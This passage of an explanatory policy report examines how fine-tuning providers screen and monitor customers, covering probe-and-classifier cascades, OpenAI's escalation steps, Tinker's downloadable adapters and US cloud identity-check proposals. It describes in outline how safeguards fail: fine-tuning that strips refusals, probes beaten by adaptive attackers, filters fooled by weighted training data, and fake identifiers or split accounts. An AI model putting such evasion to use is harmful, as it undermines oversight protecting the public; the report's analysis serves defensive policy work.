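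This would hardly affect the bicycle shop, but it could make a tuned model useless to a security firm. Schwarz found that training on matched pairs restored the distinction in the three models he tried, so the problem comes at least partly from the examples. Even a better probe can't detect whether the firm has permission to test a particular network, since the request may not contain that information. OpenAI's vetting for Daybreak could supply it.

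### A cheap check followed by a better one

Google and Anthropic both use probes on their general-purpose models and send doubtful cases to a classifier that needs more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system uses the probe's result if the score is below a low cut-off or above a high one, and sends anything in between to a language model. In the paper's tests, using the language model on 8% of requests produced fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the estimates are uncertain.

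The simpler probes struggled with long inputs because they average their scores over all the words, so one harmful paragraph in a long document barely changes the result. Kramár and colleagues got better results by looking for the highest-scoring passage. They made little progress against attackers who adapt to the probe, and think the problem may be impossible to fix.

At Anthropic, a probe screens all of Claude's traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This adds about 1% to the computing required, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system refuses 0.05% of real traffic, and that more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it produced no single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

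Neither company reports how well its system works on customers' tuned models. But the figures suggest that a provider could afford to check every request, as a bank's software checks every payment. The provider can also adjust the check to the customer. FinCEN expects a bank's monitoring to be proportionate to its risks, and a provider could similarly use a lower cut-off for a model that an auditing agent had scored 8 than for one it had scored 2.

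Reviewing alerts costs more than producing them, which tempts a provider to raise the cut-off until its staff can keep up. In its manual for bank examiners, the FFIEC says the volume of alerts should not depend solely on existing staffing.

Even a low false positive rate produces many false alerts when the provider checks every message. If the bicycle shop's model answers 100 emails a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of them, it will raise about 18 false alarms a year. A provider that closed accounts after one alert would soon lose most of its busy customers, so it needs milder responses to early alerts.

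### From a delayed reply to a closed account

OpenAI's mildest response to a user who seems to be breaking its rules is to delay the model's answer. Models often send their answers a few words at a time, and OpenAI may hold back the first words while it runs more checks. If the request fails these checks, the user sees nothing, but an honest user flagged by mistake waits only a few extra moments if the request passes.

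OpenAI can apply this response to a single user if the business marks each request with a code for that user, which OpenAI calls a safety identifier. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends creating the code by scrambling a username or email address, so that OpenAI can recognise the user without learning who they are. For visitors who haven't logged in, the business can send a code for the session. Identifiers are optional, and a business that uses them has to send them separately to each of OpenAI's interfaces.

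If OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's identifier from its models. The business can have notices about such cases sent to its support staff. The business also has to stop the person from opening another account, and OpenAI suggests requiring a login and perhaps a credit card or ID.

For a tuned model, identifiers could also help the provider find the cause of a problem. If all the alerts at the bicycle shop come from one of its 2,000 customers, that person is probably misusing the model. If the model gives harmful answers to dozens of customers, the training has probably damaged it, and blocking them won't help. Identifiers are much less useful when the business itself is dishonest, because it can leave them out or make up new ones. The provider then has to count alerts for the whole account.

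OpenAI does this too, with a series of steps that resembles a bank's:

| | Bank | OpenAI, for GPT-5 and later |
|---|---|---|
| After an alert | An analyst investigates | Software may delay the reply and run more checks |
| If it keeps happening | Staff escalate accounts with repeated SARs | The business gets an error and a warning email |
| If it still continues | The bank considers closing the account | The business loses access, usually after seven days |

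Banks rely more on human judgement when deciding whether to close an account. According to the US credit union regulator (NCUA, 2021), each institution makes this decision itself and generally has rules for when senior managers and lawyers must review it. OpenAI's guide to its safety checks describes a classifier and a time limit but no such review.

OpenAI is also more open with the customer. A bank must keep its suspicious activity reports secret, whereas OpenAI warns the business and usually gives it a week to respond. The warning gives an honest business time to find the person responsible, but it also alerts a dishonest one. The difference makes some sense, because a bank's reports support investigations that may last for years, while OpenAI mainly wants the requests to stop. OpenAI also has less time to act, since investigators can sometimes freeze stolen money after a payment, but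 nobody can take back dangerous instructions once a user has read them.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to tuned models. OpenAI describes the warnings and loss of access for GPT-5 and later models, but its fine-tuning guide lists only models from the older GPT-4.1 family for training. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) promised continuous automated safety tests of tuned models and monitoring of their use, but gave no detection rates and did not explain what would happen to a customer whose model failed a later test.

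## Tinker and other services that train open-weight models

Some fine-tuning services let customers download their tuned models and run them without any monitoring. One is Tinker, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025 to train open-weight models. Such services matter more now that OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service.

### What the customer controls

A Tinker customer writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer and directs the training step by step, rather than uploading a file and waiting for a finished model. Thinking Machines Lab supplies the expensive chips. The company describes four basic commands: one works out from a batch of examples how the weights should change, a second makes the change, a third gets an answer from the model, and a fourth saves a copy. The customer also chooses the loss function, the formula that defines what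 the training should improve.

Tinker started with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. It has since added more than 20, including Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, and Thinking Machines Lab's own Inkling. The largest have about a trillion parameters.

Customers can download the result and run it elsewhere, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, an introduction for developers. The download is small because Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains only a small adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and d columns, the tuned model uses

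$$W' = W + BA$$

where B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 4,096 and r = 32, the original table has about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. A sample listing in Thinking Machines Lab's documentation shows adapters of roughly 100 megabytes, which a home internet connection can download in under a minute. An adapter does nothing without the original model, but anyone can download that too.

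### From a waitlist to open sign-up

At launch, Thinking Machines Lab admitted Tinker customers from a waitlist, and its announcement gave no criteria for choosing them. BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* suggested that this vetting could help prevent abuse, but that was BGR's own interpretation. A new service may also use a waitlist because it is short of chips. The waitlist ended on 12 December 2025, when Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker: General Availability and Vision Input* invited everyone to sign up.

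Screening now relies mostly on what customers say about themselves. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), customers must give accurate account information and not hide their identity. They also confirm that neither they nor any party owning 50% or more of them is under sanctions. A US bank, by contrast, would have to identify a company's owners itself.

Tinker's terms prohibit harmful, fraudulent and illegal uses, and give Thinking Machines Lab the "right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' data and activity, by software or by hand. But neither the terms nor the introduction for developers describes an identity check, a scan of the data before training, or a test of the tuned model before download. The company may run checks that it doesn't publish, but if so, they didn't stop Costa and Vicente's insecure-code jobs.

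The rules also forbid uploading health or financial information, so a hospital would need a separate agreement before using Tinker for patient records. The ban spares the provider some of the most sensitive files it might otherwise have to screen.

Together AI has a similar service, in which customers write their own training program for models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi and own the result. CRMA AI, a small provider, has a simpler service in which the customer uploads data, picks a model and downloads the resulting adapter. Under its *Terms of Service & API Usage Policy*, CRMA AI offers a demonstration chat for trying out the model but doesn't run it for the customer afterwards. It therefore can't monitor its customers' models in real use, while Thinking Machines Lab can monitor those that customers leave on Tinker.

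### After the download

Once a customer has downloaded the adapter, the provider can't see what people ask the model, delay a suspicious answer or switch the model off. Probes and user codes are useless too, because requests no longer pass through the provider's computers.

A ban also comes too late to recover adapters that a customer has already downloaded. Thinking Machines Lab can suspend a customer immediately for breaking its rules, and an expelled customer may lose any adapters still on the server. When a contract ends for other reasons, the company normally tries to keep the customer's data and weights available for another 30 days, but customers expelled for a breach don't get this grace period.

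Contracts can also restrict how people use a model after they download it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets conditions for anyone who downloads the company's own models, including modified versions. This gives the company a legal claim against someone who misuses one, but it can act only if it learns of the misuse.

The last technical check is therefore a test that the model must pass before release. On Tinker, it isn't obvious when to run that test. Customers can query a model while it is still training, so there is no clear point at which training ends and use begins. The most natural time is when a customer asks to download a saved copy. The provider could test each copy before exporting it, and let the customer keep experimenting on its servers in the meantime.

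The provider can't correct a mistake after the weights are downloaded, so it has reason to be stricter about export than about hosted use. It could run a model it has doubts about on its own servers, with monitoring, but refuse to release the weights. That would work for the customer whose model became unsafe only in Kashmiri, but not for a company that needs the model on its own machines.

Without screening, monitoring mostly covers customers who are unlikely to misuse their models. The bicycle shop would probably leave its model with a provider because running one is a nuisance, but somebody planning a fraud has a good reason to download it. Thinking Machines Lab asks customers who want to run a model on Tinker in production to email a description of their use, according to its *Models & Pricing*. It asks about volume and speed in the same email, so this looks more like capacity planning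 than vetting. Customers who take their models elsewhere don't have to send the email.

The person who runs a downloaded model may not be the person who trained it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* describes one command that lets a customer publish a saved model for other Tinker users to load, and another that uploads it to Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models.

### Training steps instead of a file

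Dataset screening depends on having a dataset to check before training starts. On Tinker, customers send examples in batches and can decide what to send next after seeing how the model responds. A provider can scan each batch, but batches that look harmless separately may be harmful in combination, so it has to keep them and examine them together to judge the whole job. Thinking Machines Lab promises to keep customers' content only as long as it needs to in order to run the service and obey the law. A provider with similar terms would have to decide whether screening counts as part of running the service.

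The text of the examples may also be insufficient, because the customer controls how the model learns from them. In many common methods, the training minimises something like

$$-\sum_i w_i \,\log p(a_i \mid u_i)$$

where uᵢ is a prompt, aᵢ an answer and wᵢ a weight. In ordinary fine-tuning every weight is 1, so the model learns to imitate every answer. A negative weight makes an answer less likely. A customer who wants a model to stop giving dangerous advice might therefore send examples of dangerous advice with negative weights, and a filter that reads only the text would reject a job that makes the model safer.

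In reinforcement learning, the weights come from the customer's reward function, which does the same job as the grader in Microsoft's service. Suppose the bicycle shop rewards replies that name the right part in under 100 words. The model writes four replies to the same email, and the shop's program gives two 1 point and the other two none. A simple method would subtract the average score, 0.5, giving the good replies a weight of +0.5 and the others −0.5. If the program runs on the shop's own computer, the provider never sees the rule, as with Microsoft's remote graders.

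The provider does see the answers and their weights, though, so it could read the highest-weighted answers and work out roughly what the customer is rewarding. This might work well for an obvious aim but poorly for a subtle one. Egler and colleagues' auditor investigated jobs with fixed datasets, so its detection rates don't show how well it would do here. Comparing the model before and after training still works, because the comparison doesn't depend on how the customer trained the model.

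### Where a refused customer can go

The main objection to screening on these services is that it only moves misuse elsewhere. Anyone can download the original model, so a refused customer can tune it at another provider, on rented chips or, if the model is small, at home. Screening then subjects honest customers to false alarms and a loss of privacy but delays dishonest ones only briefly.

The prices support the objection. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists the July 2026 price of training the small model Qwen3-8B on Tinker as $0.44 per million tokens, and Thinking Machines Lab has since announced price cuts. If the shop's 50 emails have about 300 tokens each, three passes through them would cost 2 cents. According to Huynh, Tinker charges two to four times the price of the raw computing for small models, so a refused customer might even save money by leaving. He was writing for a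 cloud company's blog, which is a reason to treat the exact ratio with caution. Together AI's *How to train your own Jev for $17* gives the price of a complete small project, a text classifier built on a 4-billion-parameter model.

Leaving a hosted service is harder for someone who wants a very large model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which fills 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compression reduces this, but few people have that kind of hardware at home. Most customers would need to rent chips, perhaps under identity rules for rented computing, or find another provider willing to take the job. Screening access to the largest open-weight models could therefore have some effect if all the major services did it, but a service that screens alone mainly sends customers to its competitors.

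### How far open-weight models trail

Defenders of screening can reply that it matters most when the hosted model is stronger than any downloadable model, because a customer who is refused access then has to use a weaker one. The size of this benefit depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days have passed since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight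 model. Amazon Ergo, the strongest open-weight model from the United States, was 177 days behind.

The research group Epoch AI uses its own index and averages over a longer period. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, separates tests with public questions from tests with private ones:

| Estimate | Distance behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
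| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

The last two estimates are probably older than the others. The difference between them still matters because developers can prepare a model for public test questions, deliberately or not, so public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. But customers can't tune unreleased models, so the gap between released models is more relevant here.

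A lead of three to ten months would be a good reason to screen customers who want to tune the newest closed models, but the public services don't offer those models. OpenAI's service stopped at GPT-4.1, and even GPT-5, which Microsoft offers in a private preview, came out well before Claude Fable 5.1. By Raschka's measure, both GPT models are weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download. The reply is sound in principle, but it mostly supports screening for a service that doesn't yet exist in public. It gives very little reason to screen on Tinker, where nearly all the models come from other developers who have already published the weights. Even Thinking Machines Lab planned to release the weights of its new Inkling 2 Small within about a week of announcing it in November.

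Open-weight models that trail closed ones can also be strong enough to do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Someone who can do that with a downloaded model may not care that a closed model is a few months ahead.

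### Convenience and skill

Another reply is that many people who would misuse a tuned model lack the skill or patience to make one themselves. Thinking Machines Lab's history gives this some support. Before Tinker, it says, training a model meant hiring specialists, finding chips, setting up software and repairing failed runs, and its first customers were researchers who already knew how to do this. The company sells convenience, so it has an interest in making the alternative sound difficult, but customers who pay two to four times the price of raw computing evidently agree with it, at least in part.

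The skill required is falling, however. Thinking Machines Lab publishes recipes for common training methods, with special instructions for AI coding agents. *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, describes a demonstration in which Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned another model by itself. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared ways of training and fixed its mistakes. The work took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426, and the tuned model's prediction error fell by about 15%. This is one example, chosen by the company, with a small model and a harmless task, but it suggests that a person who can describe what they want may soon need little knowledge of training.

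Skill also matters less when people share the results, because once one competent person publishes a harmful adapter, everyone else only has to download it. There seems to be no public study of how skilled the people who misuse tuned models are, so nobody can say how many a refusal would stop. A refusal probably stops some impulsive people but very few determined ones.

The objection is much weaker for customers who mean no harm. The bicycle shop has no reason to take its emails to a less careful provider, and it would probably want to know if its model had stopped refusing dangerous requests. Under Tinker's standard terms, the shop carries most of the risk if nobody tells it. Thinking Machines Lab accepts no responsibility for tuned models, and customers agree to cover its losses if their tuning leads to claims against it. In most cases, it limits its liability to a customer to $100 or the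 past year's fees, whichever is greater. The shop would be wise to run a safety test itself before putting the model on its website.

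## The US proposal for identity checks by cloud providers

A customer rejected by every fine-tuning service can still rent chips from a cloud company and run the training there. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report some customers who train large AI models. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), borrows much of its structure from banking law.

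### Still a proposal in late 2026

The proposal is based on two presidential orders. The first, Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, required Commerce to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The second, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, added the reports on AI training and made US companies responsible for checks by their foreign resellers.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) records the revocation and still lists the 2021 order among the steps taken against foreign cyberattacks. A presidential order therefore still supports the identity checks, but not the AI reports. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, described the rule in March 2025 as proposed but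 not enacted. There is no sign that Commerce has finalised or formally withdrawn the rule since.

The Commerce Department has meanwhile restricted cloud computing through export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop foreign companies from getting around chip controls by renting the chips in a third country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is far more than a small fine-tuning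 job uses.

### What cloud companies would have to learn

The 2024 proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", including free trials. This means rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their own choosing. The duties would fall on US companies, including US resellers. A US company would have to make its foreign resellers run the same checks. If it knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings, it would have to drop that reseller within 30 days.

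A cloud provider would first have to find out whether a customer is foreign. The proposed rule would not cover US customers owned entirely by US persons, but the provider could identify them only by asking every customer.

A cloud provider would collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would also have to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a business customer or exercises substantial control over it. Before opening the account, the provider would have to verify enough of this information to form a reasonable belief about who the customer is, which is also the standard for banks. The Commerce Department left out national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome to verify. Providers would keep the records for two years after the account closes or the customer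 last uses it, while banks must keep theirs for five years after closure.

A company could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good program for detecting abuse. The program would have to look for warning signs, such as suspicious documents or unusual account activity, and respond to them. Commerce would also consider whether the company helped investigators and shared information with other providers. Such a program would suit fine-tuning better than the identity checks.

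The exemption would not cover reports on AI training. These must include the customer's name, owners and payment details, so even an exempt company would need to collect that information from some customers.

### When a company would have to report training

A company would have 15 days to report a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The duty would apply if the company knew about the training, was aware that it was highly probable, or deliberately avoided the facts. The report would include the customer's identity, the expected amount of computing, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the model's weights.

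The definition of a large model builds on the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and can perform seriously dangerous tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A model with safeguards can still meet the definition.

Commerce planned to publish the exact technical conditions later and suggested they might include the amount of computing used to pre-train the model, but the proposal sets no figure. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could capture every sufficiently large model.

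### Whether a fine-tuning service falls under the rule

A service like OpenAI's, where customers only upload a file, probably doesn't meet the definition, because customers can't run their own software on the provider's computers. Tinker is a closer case because its customers write their own training programs, though they run them on their own computers. Microsoft also sells ordinary cloud computing, so it would have to identify foreign customers who opened a general cloud account, even if they only wanted a tuned model.

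Other parts of the proposal point towards broader coverage. Commerce explains that the definition includes all services in which a customer contracts for access to hardware that somebody else controls. Two of its examples involve a US company that agrees to train a model for a foreign one, which is close to what a fine-tuning provider does. In one, the US company must report the training even though its computers are in another company's building. But the reporting duty applies only to infrastructure providers, and it is unclear from the examples whether training a model for someone is enough to make a company one.

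Outside readers disagreed about the proposed rule's scope. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order*, expected it to cover a comparatively narrow group, such as the largest cloud companies and certain data-centre operators. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, called the scope overbroad and complained that key terms lacked coherent definitions. The complaint seems fair, at least for fine-tuning.

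### How close a fine-tuning job comes to the trigger

Biden's order used a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations for the models it wanted cloud companies to report. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens it processes. Three passes through the bicycle shop's emails come to about 45,000 tokens. The table compares this job with a much larger one:

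| Job | Operations | Jobs needed to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's emails, model with 8 billion parameters | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 46 billion |
| Shop's emails, model with 1 trillion parameters | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 370 million |
| 800,000 examples of 1,000 tokens, model with 1 trillion parameters | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 21,000 |

If Commerce counted only the computation used by the customer's own job, no ordinary fine-tuning job would come close to the threshold. A job that trained on Qi and colleagues' ten harmful examples would fall far below it, as would one that trained on the shop's emails.

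The proposal would cover more fine-tuning if the threshold applied to the original model's training. It defines training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes fine-tuning. A Canadian bicycle shop that tuned a sufficiently large model on 50 emails could then trigger a report. Commerce probably didn't intend this, since the information it wanted suits large projects, but the wording doesn't rule it out. Under this interpretation, Commerce would receive a report about every foreign customer who tuned a large enough model, most of them harmless, whereas under the first it would hear about almost no harmful fine-tuning.

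### Egan and Heim's case for a computing threshold

Three months before Commerce published its proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a scheme aimed only at the largest AI projects. It suggested initially setting the threshold at the computing used to train models such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, which would have captured only a handful of models at the time. The government would review the threshold regularly, because better methods can produce the same model with less computing.

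Cloud companies already bill by the hour for each type of chip, so they could estimate a customer's total computing use without seeing the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested warning customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either about as much computing as a leading AI developer or far less.

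The scheme would also support export controls. The US keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Egan and Heim wanted Commerce to require a licence before a cloud company could provide listed organisations with computing above the threshold. They preferred this to a ban on all Chinese customers, which could drive business to other countries. Rented computing is also easier to control than exported chips, because the provider can switch it off.

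A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting a project among several accounts or cloud companies. Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies share information to detect this, using cryptographic methods to protect other customers' privacy. They warned that US competition law might hinder this sharing and recommended official guidance.

A computing threshold can identify customers who train powerful models from scratch, because that takes enormous amounts of computing. Fine-tuning takes far less because the model has already been trained. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, about 250 million times as much as the fine-tuning job in which Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A threshold low enough to cover that job would cover almost every customer.

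Egan and Heim acknowledge that some dangerous models can be trained with little computing power. They leave these to other safeguards, because monitoring everyone would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. A fine-tuning provider could adopt their idea of stricter checks for riskier projects, but it would have to base them on the capabilities of the model being fine-tuned instead of the size of the job. It would also lose the privacy advantage of only counting chip-hours, because it would have to inspect the training data to tell harmful examples from ordinary business records such as invoices.

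### Objections from industry

Commerce received 21 comments on an outline of the identity checks in 2021 and answered some of them in the 2024 proposal. Most commenters who discussed cost expected it to be substantial. Commerce estimated the total at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years. The range is wide because Commerce didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. The low estimate covers 25 companies at an average of about $11,000 each, and the high estimate covers 1,837 at about $93,000 each. The high estimate includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, although Commerce thought most of them would be unaffected. Commerce could not put a monetary value on the benefits.

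About 99% of those resellers have fewer than 500 employees. Commerce refused to exempt small firms as a group because attackers could then use them, but it would let a reseller adopt its supplier's identity program. The reseller would not have to design its own program, but it would still have to check its customers. Commerce estimated that each check would take 20 minutes.

Commenters also raised European and Californian privacy law. Commerce replied that these laws either did not protect the information or exempted it, but did not name the exemptions. Its decision not to require national identification numbers does more to protect customers in practice.

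Others warned that customers would move to foreign cloud companies because of Commerce's proposed power to restrict accounts from particular countries or people. Commerce promised to consider the competitive harm before using that power. It made no similar promise about the routine identity checks, which could also put customers off. Egan and Heim recognised the same risk in their own scheme and wanted the US to persuade other countries to adopt matching rules.

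The most serious objection is that capable attackers would get past the checks anyway. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, gives the example of Volt Typhoon in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). This Chinese state-sponsored group used valid accounts and stayed hidden for a long time. ITIF also feared that the checks would take resources away from finding attackers. i2Coalition argued that Commerce had little evidence that the rule would work. Commerce has not answered the 2024 comments in a final rule.

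The proposal's original reasoning partly answers the objection. One purpose of the identity checks is to leave records that investigators can use after attackers abandon one rented server and move to another, although stolen accounts would still mislead investigators.

### Duties and protections compared with a bank's

| | US bank | Cloud company under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity it must verify | Every customer who opens an account | Foreign customers and foreign owners |
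| What triggers a report | Suspected crime, or large cash transactions | A foreign customer training a large AI model |
| Who receives the report | FinCEN, part of the Treasury | Bureau of Industry and Security, part of Commerce |
| May it tell the customer? | Not about a suspicious activity report | No ban |
| Who checks its work | Bank examiners | Commerce, which chooses whom to assess |

Unlike a suspicious activity report, the AI report doesn't depend on the customer doing anything suspicious. A foreign university training a large model for weather research could trigger one. A cloud company that suspected a customer of building a small fraud model would have no general duty to report it. Commerce asked for comments on whether to also require reports of warning signs, which would have brought the rule closer to bank law.

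The proposed rule doesn't give cloud providers an equivalent of the legal protection that banks get when they report a customer. The law behind the rule, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, protects people who act in good faith under its regulations, so it might cover a report that the rule required. But the rule never took effect, so a fine-tuning provider that voluntarily reported a suspicious training job would have to look for protection in its contract with the customer or in other laws.

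Cloud companies would have to certify each year that their identity programs met the rule and that they had tracked the customers they could not verify. Commerce could inspect the written program, request an audit and demand changes. Civil penalties could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

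Commerce planned for little staff time to review the notifications. It estimated the cost to the government at $409,200, assuming two employees would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications. At Commerce's own hourly rate, that work would cost about $1.02 million. Even the corrected figure is far below the $229 million that Egan and Heim cite for FinCEN in the 2024 federal budget, though FinCEN does much more than review identity programs.

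Egan and Heim also worried that regulators would know less about the technology than the companies they inspected. They suggested hiring outside experts and paying employees who report violations. They pointed out that US authorities didn't enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.
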